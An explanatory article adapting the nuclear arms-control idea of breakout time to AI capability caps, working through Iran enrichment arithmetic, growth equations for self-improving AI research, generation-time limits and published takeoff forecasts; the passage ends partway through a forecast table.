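# AI breakout time: estimating how long it takes to get from a capability cap to self-improving AI

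## What breakout time means for nuclear weapons and for AI

In AI governance, breakout time is how long a capable actor, such as a state or a large company, would need to get from the level of AI that the rules permit to a defined dangerous level. It matters to anyone who wants governments to set a capability cap, an agreed or legal limit on how capable AI systems may be. Even if the permitted level is harmless in itself, a cap can fail if someone who breaks it can reach the dangerous level before others notice and respond. People who work on these caps worry most about AI that improves itself without human help and about superintelligence (ASI), which is AI vastly better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

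The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, especially the negotiations over Iran's uranium programme. There it means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Analysts can calculate it by division, using quantities that inspectors can measure. AI breakout time has the same form, but nobody can yet measure its quantities nearly as well, and one of them changes as the work proceeds.

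### The nuclear calculation

Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope bomb-makers need. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges.

Breakout time is the amount of material still needed divided by the rate of production. Suppose a bomb takes 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium and a country's plant can make 5 kg a month. Starting from nothing, the country needs five months to make enough for a bomb. If it already has 15 kg, it needs 10 kg more and is two months away. If it then doubles its centrifuges, it is one month away. An agreement can therefore lengthen breakout time by shrinking the stockpile, slowing production, or both.

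Real stockpiles consist mostly of partly enriched uranium, so analysts measure enrichment work, in separative work units (SWU), instead of kilograms. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, calculated Iran's breakout time this way in early 2015 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Enriching natural uranium into enough material for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges, each doing about 1 SWU a year, so it would have needed about 0.56 of a year, or six to seven months. But Iran also had tonnes of uranium already enriched to 3.5%, and feeding that into the centrifuges cut the time to three months.

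Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser call such a stock "stored enrichment work", a phrase that appears in FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort of enriching it to 90%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). A country with a stock of 20% uranium is therefore most of the way to a weapon, though the percentage makes it look less than a quarter of the way there.

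### The one-year target of the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. It could enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. On Heinonen's figures, 5,060 centrifuges need just under a year to do 5,000 SWU, not counting the small permitted stock. The official estimate was similar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits would have kept Iran at least one year from a bomb's worth of uranium for at least ten years. Before an interim deal in 2013, the figure had been two to three months.

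Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, later said the one-year breakout time was meant to allow time "to generate an international response to any Iranian move to build weapons". Heinonen divided the year into time to detect a violation and time to act on it. If Iran made no effort to hide a violation at a known site, inspectors would catch it within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did try to hide it, laboratory analysis of environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations would take at least one more. Other governments would then have had only three or four months of the year left to act.

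The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium. Israeli and American airstrikes followed in June 2025 and February 2026. Inspectors have not seen the damaged sites since, and it is unclear how far the strikes set the programme back.

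Iran's history is relevant to AI because inspectors can't take away knowledge. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran had returned to the deal's limits, its breakout time would have grown again but stayed under a year. This was because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

### What the estimates leave out

Besides enriching enough uranium gas for a bomb, Iran would have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, build the explosive device around it and fit the weapon to a missile. When the deal was struck, US intelligence estimated that this work would take about a year and assumed that Iran could do it while enriching the uranium, so the total was also about a year. Seven years later, in the spring of 2022, American officials said the uranium could take as little as one week and the rest about a year.

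The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* notes that such calculations also assume the machines perform perfectly, which is unlikely even without sabotage. Gary Samore, who directs a Middle East research centre at Brandeis University, compares estimating breakout time to predicting an athlete's time in an event new to the athlete. The standard estimate is for one weapon, but a country that breaks out would probably want several.

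A country's breakout time also doesn't show whether it intends to build a bomb. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's fell from about twelve months to three to six months. The Arms Control Association still saw no sign that Iran's leaders had moved towards building a bomb. They were notifying inspectors of each step they took and using the steps as leverage.

A more serious objection is that breakout time measures the wrong route. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, distinguishes three routes. In a breakout, a country races to make weapons-grade uranium at its declared plants. In a "sneak-out", it does so at secret plants. In a "creep-out", it slowly expands its open activities without provoking a response. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, reviewed the six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments (Iran, Iraq, North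 Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria). All six had worked in secret, and none had tried to divert declared material while inspectors were monitoring it. He concluded that American negotiators should make concessions on centrifuge numbers, which determine breakout time, in exchange for more power to look for hidden plants.

The record supports Acton on which route violators choose, but it is weaker evidence that focusing on breakout time was a mistake. Cheats may have avoided declared plants because inspectors watched them closely and the limits made a dash for a bomb slow. Sneaking out is also hard. Samore points out that a secret enrichment plant takes years to build, and that leaks and espionage exposed Iran's earlier attempts.

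### Carrying the idea over to AI

In September 2026, ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, an advocate of an AI pause proposed designing one around breakout time. Regulators would cap AI capabilities at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a chosen length of time, which the advocate suggests should be two to three years, to reach gravely dangerous AI. They would lower the cap if circumstances changed. Other pause proposals usually freeze every company where it stands, forbid some dangerous capability, or limit how many chips one owner may hold or how much computation may go into one training run.

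The case for this is that a model unable to do serious harm may still be so useful to AI researchers that a team with a copy could build a harmful one within months. A rule that forbids only harmful models would allow the team to have that first model.

For AI, the stock is the best AI system the team can start from, plus what the team knows about building AI. The rate depends on the team's chips, its researchers and how much the AI itself helps. Regulators can allow more of one in exchange for less of the other. For example, a pause that permits a stronger model might leave the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model but twice as many chips.

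The most useful similarity between the two cases is in the supply chain. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and frontier AI needs advanced chips, and few firms can make the machines that produce them. The bottleneck is narrower for AI. Several countries can supply the special steel and carbon fibre that centrifuges require, but a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and relies on one German company, Zeiss, for the optics. An authority that controlled those two firms could limit how many new chips anyone gets.

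It could do much less about the chips that already exist. The Iran deal bound a country that had no bombs and whose programme inspectors already knew well. An AI agreement would begin with a very large stock of chips in private hands, much of it poorly monitored. Unlike finished warheads, those chips are also productive, since their owners can use them to make more capable AI.

Model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, also differ from uranium in that they can be copied. The leading companies keep their best models' weights private and let customers use the models only over the internet. Deleting those weights would push everyone's starting point back, much as diluting its 20% uranium lengthened Iran's breakout time. But the starting point could fall no further than the best models whose weights anyone can download, which the proposal's author put six to eight months behind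 the leaders in September 2026. Inspectors can weigh a uranium stock to confirm that none is missing, but watching a company delete its weights doesn't rule out a second copy held by the company or a thief. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds that stolen AI software could let a thief build stronger systems without first assembling a workforce of skilled researchers.

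The most important difference for calculating breakout time is that AI speeds up its own development. Researchers use a better AI model to write code, run experiments and improve training, so the next model arrives sooner, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not make the centrifuges spin faster. If three equal steps separate today's AI from the dangerous level and each takes a year, a cap one step up leaves two years. If each step instead takes half as long as the one before, the steps take twelve, six and three months. The same cap then leaves nine months, and a cap two steps up leaves three.

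The nuclear case has some feedback too, since Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges raised its later rate of enrichment. But that feedback was slow, and analysts could see much of it in the centrifuge counts. With AI, feedback may largely determine the breakout time, and researchers have to estimate how strong it is.

### Open withdrawal and covert projects

The distinction between breakout and sneak-out also applies to AI. Breakout corresponds to open withdrawal, which means publicly leaving an agreement and resuming development with all available chips. Sneak-out corresponds to a covert project, which means secretly breaking the agreement by continuing development with whatever chips the project's owners can keep hidden. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040, includes extensive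 plans for dealing with covert projects.

One cap therefore has at least two breakout times. After an open withdrawal, progress is fast, but the other parties know on the first day and have the whole interval to respond. A covert project has fewer chips and should be slower, but its rivals can start responding only when they find it. A secret project that takes three years and goes unnoticed for two and a half leaves them six months to respond, half as long as an open project that takes twelve months.

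Acton's finding would suggest that cheats prefer secrecy with AI too, though he was writing about a world in which inspectors already watched every declared plant closely. There is no comparable inspection system for AI data centres. Hiding could also be quicker for AI than it was for uranium. Iran had to build its secret plants first, which took years and gave foreign intelligence services time to find them. A state that hid some of the chips it already owned could skip much of that stage.

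The AI counterpart of nuclear creep-out is the slow spread of better algorithms. If someone publishes a method that gets more out of the same chips, breakout time shrinks for everyone, even if every party obeys the cap. This is why the permitted level in the September proposal can be lowered.

### The two ends of the interval

A breakout estimate for AI is only meaningful if it states where the interval starts and ends. Forecasters have names for several points along the way, and the most widely used come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists them in order of increasing ability.

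A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate AI research, including what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the arrival of SAR, roughly, as the point when a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all the humans than have the best human team in the world and no AI.

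Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, not only research. It probably comes later than SAR, because it has to overcome every remaining weakness, such as in vision. The AI Futures Project defines ASI, a higher milestone, as AI that beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional. The group acknowledges that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the spacing between SAR and the two general milestones is less certain than their order.

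Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process that comes in degrees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this point in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for a speed limit to prevent what he terms full RSI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, AI companies use their models for tasks such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other, AI models would build their successor, "which in turn builds its successor", with no human intervention or understanding. Only the far end is full RSI, which Amodei wrote that AI could not yet do but might be able to do in the near future.

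Clymer and colleagues mark a point partway along the same spectrum. They count AI as automating most of a company's research once losing the AI would hurt productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. A company can pass that point and still depend on its people. The middle of the spectrum determines how fast an actor moves, and full RSI is one possible endpoint of the breakout interval.

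The September proposal also counts the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons as an endpoint, and an AI system might reach it without improving itself at all. Clymer and colleagues define a danger point at which AI agents can improve quickly, say within a year, until they could cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would need help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Because this definition already includes a breakout time, an agreement that aims to stay a year short of the danger point is in effect staying up to two years short of the catastrophe itself. Its figure therefore cannot be compared directly with one that measures the time to the catastrophe.

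### Why "human-level" is not a usable cap

The phrase "human-level AI" covers systems with very different breakout times, which makes it a problem as a cap, and the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the same problem. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, compares two definitions of AGI. OpenAI's requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Wikipedia's requires AI that matches or surpasses humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One commentator, Dean Ball, said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had basically reached AGI. The newsletter disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit. People would have trouble enforcing a cap at AGI if they cannot agree whether a model already on sale has reached it.

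Suppose first that "human-level" means as good as the best humans, including the best AI researchers. The cap then permits SAR. An actor that leaves the agreement already has AI that can do all the research needed to build the next generation, so it needs only enough chips and a decision to take people out of the process. Breakout time to full RSI is therefore close to zero, but the time from full RSI to ASI could still be long. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, it ranged from months to cases in which progress stalled and ASI had to wait for more computing power.

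Now suppose it means as good as an average professional. A team starting from such a system still has to raise it to the level of the best researchers, with human experts doing part of the work, before the AI takes over. This lengthens the intervals to full RSI and to ASI by the same amount.

| Cap set at | Time left to full RSI | Time left to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Average professional, AI research included | Has to be estimated | The time to full RSI plus the time from there to ASI |
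| SAR | Near zero | Has to be estimated |
| TED-AI | Near zero | Probably shorter than from SAR |

The words "AI research included" in the table are necessary because ability at AI research affects breakout time far more than average ability does. AI systems have uneven abilities, and one that fails at running a vending machine may be excellent at writing code. A cap on average ability across many occupations could therefore allow a system that is mediocre at most of them but already superhuman at AI research.

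### The forms a cap can take

The most direct cap forbids companies to train or use AI above a stated capability level, which evaluators would have to measure with tests. A training-compute threshold limits the computation that may go into a single training run, because more computation generally yields a more capable model. A cap on research compute limits the share of its chips that a company may use for AI research and development, but lets it use the rest to serve customers. A waiting period, sometimes called a deployment lag, delays the use of a new model for AI research. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first.

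The first two restrict what an actor already has when it breaks the rules. The limit on research compute and the waiting period mainly slow companies that obey. A state that withdraws can drop both at once, so their effect on breakout time depends on how much they have held back its AI by then.

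## Growth equations: why small errors in the feedback become large errors in the date

AI speeds up its own development, so dividing the whole distance by a single rate, as one can for uranium, gives the wrong answer. One can instead cut the distance into short steps, divide each step by the rate at that point, and add up the resulting times.

### The breakout integral

Let x stand for AI capability, c for the level of the cap and D for the dangerous level. Let v be the rate, in units a year, at which human researchers alone would raise x. The progress multiplier, m(x), is how many times faster than that AI progress runs when the researchers have AI of level x to help them. At level x the team moves at v · m(x) units a year, so a small step dx takes dx / (v · m(x)) years. Adding up the steps from the cap to the dangerous level gives an integral:

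breakout time = ∫ dx / (v · m(x)), from x = c to x = D

If m is constant, the integral reduces to (D − c) / (v · m). That is the nuclear formula.

Suppose that D is 10, that humans alone advance 1 unit a year, and that m starts at 1 when x = 0 and doubles every 2 units. So m is 2 at x = 2, 8 at x = 6 and 32 at the dangerous level. The integral is (2 / ln 2) × (2^(−c/2) − 2^(−D/2)). Breakout takes about 1.35 years from a cap at 2 and about 0.27 years, a little over three months, from a cap at 6. Ignoring the AI's help would give estimates of 8 years and 4 years.

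| Cap (dangerous level = 10) | Years with no AI help | Years if m doubles every 3 units | Years if m doubles every 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.90 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.30 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Raising the cap from 2 to 6 halves the distance left, but in the last column it removes four-fifths of the time.

If human researchers are twice as fast as assumed, every figure in the table halves, wherever the cap is. But an error in how quickly m grows changes the figures more when the cap is higher. The last two columns differ by a factor of 1.4 for a cap at 0, 2.4 for a cap at 6 and 2.8 for a cap at 8.

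Most of that second error comes from extrapolating m to a level where nobody has measured it. If regulators knew that m was 8 at x = 6, and were unsure only about how it grows from there, the two growth rates would give similar estimates of 0.27 and 0.33 years. So the estimate improves much once AI reaches the cap, but regulators will have chosen the cap by then.

There is also no agreed unit for x. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same integral and illustrates the problem with chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Changing the scale can change an extrapolation, because it changes what counts as a steady trend. It doesn't change the breakout time itself if one converts the cap, the dangerous level and the rate to the new scale.

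### The returns parameter

Economists' models of research let us derive the acceleration instead of assuming it. In the simplest case, the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, so progress can speed up only through better software. If progress keeps speeding up, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

Everything then depends on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The derivation takes three steps:

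1. For software to double once, the total effort ever spent on it must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

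Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, mainly by comparing past research inputs with the software gains that followed. The table shows what that range means for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, as a multiple of the first |
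|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 18,000 |

If the first doubling takes a month, all ten doublings take two and a half months at the top of the range, about six months at the median, and 1,500 years at the bottom.

These results fit into the breakout integral if one unit of x is one doubling of software. With each doubling, ideas get harder to find, which lowers v, and the AI workforce grows, which raises m. The net speed, v · m, doubles every r / (r − 1) units. That is every 2 units at r = 2 and every 3 units at r = 1.5, the two cases in the earlier example. At r = 1.2 it is every 6 units, and at r = 1 the speed never rises.

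The formula 2^(1/r − 1) assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the pace of progress. In Davidson and Houlden's full model, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time. The value of p is 1 under the simple formula's assumption, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experiments. A low p makes both acceleration and fading more gradual, but it doesn't affect which of the two happens.

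*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with a higher p. It averages estimates from three subfields of AI to get a p of 1.40 and an r of about 1.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. It starts from a recent doubling time of 4.5 months and finds that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. This p is odd, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, whereas economists usually assume it would less than double it. With p at 1 and r unchanged, the same calculation gives about 23 months.

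### Why values of r near 1 are the hardest to work with

The time needed for ten doublings is most sensitive to r when r is low. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the total from 18,000 times the length of the first doubling to about 1,000 times. But this makes no practical difference, because either way the dangerous level is out of reach without more chips. The exact value also matters little when r is high, because a breakout at either 3.2 or 3.6 would be too fast for most governments to respond to.

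When r is near 1, a small error in its estimate can change the forecast from progress that speeds up to progress that slows down. Ten doublings together take 7.7 times as long as the first if r is 1.1, and 14.5 times as long if r is 0.9. For thirty doublings, the gap widens to about 14 times versus 113 times. The evidence does not settle whether r is above or below 1. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues use run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals around them extend below 1.

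The value of r also falls as software approaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting a fixed amount from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at a ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it falls below 1 after about three doublings with the lowest ceiling and about nine with the highest. Such an explosion could therefore end before software had improved a thousandfold.

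Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows the same sensitivity in a model with different equations. He places AGI halfway to a capability ceiling and ASI four-fifths of the way, and varies only the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research. The numbers are illustrative, and he set the no-feedback case to match surveys of experts.

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
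|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 53 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Doubling the feedback from 3 to 6 shortens the time to AGI by about a third, but it shortens the interval after AGI, which is the breakout time for a cap set at AGI, by more than three-quarters. Two forecasters could therefore roughly agree on when AI will reach a cap and still disagree widely about how long a violator would then need to break out.

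Burtsev also finds that a system just past the point where feedback becomes self-amplifying looks, at first, like one that is only speeding up. The reverse mistake is also possible, because a company that spends more on chips and staff can progress very fast without any self-amplification. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much each gain in AI ability adds to the next round of research, which a graph of benchmark scores doesn't show.

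*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) attempts that measurement using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On the paper's rough figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The average since early 2025 has been about 9% per point. This figure comes from spreading the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey over the 16 points that the company's public models gained.

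In the breakout integral, m has been doubling every eight points and would need to double about every five to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true average further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so the current gain would be higher than the average over a year and a half.

### Generation time

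In the equations so far, any r that stays above 1 implies infinite progress by a definite date. At r = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the whole infinite series takes only about 9.2 times as long as the first doubling. The curve climbs towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote or a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Researchers use such curves because they may fit well for much of the growth, before some limit slows progress.

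He objects that the equations let each improvement feed back instantly. Researchers have to design a better model, train it, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. He calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback also rises in steps, each about a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. A delay that short hardly matters, but in AI a single training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

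If every generation takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, then only a finite number of generations can fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total on any date is finite and the growth curve can't have a vertical asymptote, however large the gains are.

Growth reaches a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes. Generations that halve in length each time meet it, but generations lasting 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. Ray Solomonoff described a halving case in 1985, in which AI did the work of improving computer chips and each doubling of chip speed also doubled the speed of the AI. If the first doubling took two years, the next would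 take one year, then half a year, and so on, reaching the singularity after four years.

The only other requirement is that the gains add up without limit, and each gain can be tiny. A loop that adds just 1/n to capability in its nth generation reaches an asymptote if its generations shorten as 1/n^1.01. If they shorten slightly more slowly, as 1/n, the loop never reaches one, even if each generation multiplies capability by an astronomical factor.

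Shrinking doubling times in the standard models do not show that generations are getting shorter, because doubling time combines how long a generation takes with how much it achieves. If every model takes three months to build but each is a bigger leap than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero even though each generation still takes three months. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, similarly notes that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

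Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops can take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software tools around it, but they change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains soon run out. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades.

### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

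In the economists' models, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that growth can also fall between these two. If capability A grows at a rate proportional to A · log(A), it eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite on every date. He says this could happen if the number of AI researchers is proportional to A and each researcher's productivity rises slightly, in proportion to log(A), as the research community grows. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in 2003 that this kind of growth was more plausible than growth to infinity.

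When feedback is instant, only a narrow class of equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, and small changes to the equation take away one of those two properties. When feedback comes in steps with a minimum length, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite at every date.

Measurements over a short period can't distinguish growth at a rate proportional to A · log(A) from growth at a rate proportional to a power of A that produces an asymptote. If both processes start with A at 10, the same growth rate of 100% a year (compounded continuously) and the same acceleration, the first reaches a thousand times its starting level after 3.2 years and a million times after 4.5. The second reaches those levels after 2.2 and 2.3 years, and hits its asymptote almost immediately afterwards.

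Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, the measure never reaches an asymptote, but an economist using the standard equation would conclude that it was heading for one.

The path he finds plausible starts with exponential progress at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress is exponential again, but much steeper, until it nears the limits of what is possible and levels off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes frictions that usually bend such growth into an S-shape well before any singularity, and adds that nobody knows where those frictions would begin for automated AI research.

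### What this changes in a breakout estimate

Ord argues that a model without a generation time cannot justify a date for the singularity, the point at which its growth becomes infinite, though the steep climb before it may still be realistic. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors, and reaches a singularity within six years. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the conditions for sustained acceleration and for a singularity are identical. The paper notes that this is a property of its model, and Ord argues that the conditions probably differ in reality.

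A breakout estimate, however, ends at a finite level. A government worried about level 10 needs to know how much the wait between generations delays reaching that level, whether or not the curve would have gone on to infinity.

Suppose that, in the worked example, m still doubles every 2 units, but the team puts a new model to work only every three months. From a cap at 6, m is 8, so three months of research produce a model at level 8. That model doubles m to 16, and three months later the next one passes level 10. Breakout therefore takes six months, compared with a little over three when feedback is instant. From a cap at 2, it takes 21 months, compared with 16.

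A floor on generation time therefore lengthens a breakout, but only up to a limit. A team that breaks out from level 6 already has AI that makes it eight times faster than humans alone. Even if the AI never improved during the breakout, the remaining 4 units of research would take only half a year. Under the same assumption, a breakout from a cap at level 2 would take four years. Slow generations can therefore delay a breakout from a low cap far more than one from a high cap. Ord warns that his result doesn't make self-improving AI safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

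Burtsev's equations, which include a delay between an improvement and its effect on research, lead to a similar limit. Each extra gain in capability can multiply by at most a fixed factor per development cycle. Once growth reaches that limit, only a shorter cycle can speed it up, because adding chips or staff doesn't raise the factor.

Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, published the closest thing to a reply the month after Ord's paper. They list long training runs among the factors that might hold back an explosion, and cite Ord for the theory, but they also describe ways around the problem. Developers can improve one model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. They say that nobody has direct evidence on how far either can go. Davidson and Houlden had already tried a version of their model in which AI companies use part of each software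 gain to make training runs faster, and their broad conclusions held. This answers the worry that retraining would stop the acceleration early, but not the argument about the asymptote, since the runs would still have a minimum length.

Besides generation time, the standard equations leave out limits on how much research can be done in parallel. In them, a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work without repeating it. He adds to the model the ability to use many researchers at once, which also improves with technology. If this ability improves as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result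 holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate, which then stops rising.

These cases could look alike in historical data, because human research teams have rarely been large enough to reach the limit. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient, and it is even less useful for estimating when one would happen. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period to see at what size extra agents stop helping.

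Generation time should be easier to observe than r, since a company knows when it started building a model and when its researchers began to use it. Ord proposes that governments require the leading companies to report their current figures, especially for the two longest stages: initial training on large amounts of text and later training on problems with checkable answers. Regulators could then estimate how many generations of AI a violator could build before they caught it.

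## Simulations of AI progress without a cap

Four models put numbers into equations of this kind to simulate AI progress. Three of them estimate how long AI takes to get from one level to a higher one, which gives a first estimate of the breakout time from a cap at the lower level. The fourth estimates how much progress happens in a year. All four describe companies developing AI as fast as they can, and none was designed to estimate a breakout time.

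### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Tom Davidson published the earliest of the four in 2023, in a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. His compute-centric framework measures AI by effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its training computation and also finds an algorithm that needs half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

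Davidson asked how long AI would take to get from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. The answer depends on how much more effective compute the second level requires and how fast effective compute grows. His best guess was that the second level requires 10,000 times as much. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year by that stage, and thought it could grow a hundredfold. Getting to the second level would take 5.7 years at the slower rate and 2 years at the faster one. But the gap could be much smaller. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and training a model three times larger takes roughly ten times the computation. If the second level requires only ten times as much effective compute, getting there would take 17 months at the slower rate and 6 months at the faster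 one.

In the full simulation, the speed changes because investors put more money into chips and research as AI becomes more valuable, and because AI takes over more of the research. AI's help with research cut the interval by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson put the odds of a crossing at about 10% in under three months, 25% in under a year, 50% in under three years and 80% in under ten, though he said these odds were still changing.

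The chance that AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to 100% in under a year falls from 25% to 10% if only AI research tasks are counted, instead of all cognitive tasks. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so it would already be speeding up its own development by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks. The chance also depends on how hard AGI is to build. His median estimate was that training AGI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. With a median of 10^31, the chance of going from 20% to 100% in under a year rises to 40%.

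He also guessed that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, mainly because companies would then have a vast amount of AI labour to put into AI research. This guess did not come from the main simulation, which he had not designed for the period after full automation. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) notes that a separate part of his report gave a 65% chance of a software intelligence explosion. In the median case, that explosion raised effective compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

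### Years of human research divided by a multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* is the research behind the last part of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which companies race to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The forecast starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that the company gets no additional computing power for training after that.

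For each gap between milestones, they estimate how many years human researchers would need to cross it without AI help, then divide by the progress multiplier. Between SAR and ASI they place a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researchers is twice their lead over the median researcher at a leading company. Their SAR is stronger than the one in the AI Futures Project's later work because it must match human researchers in skill and also be 30 times faster and more numerous.

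| Gap | Years for humans alone (80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5 and 25 | 0.3 years |
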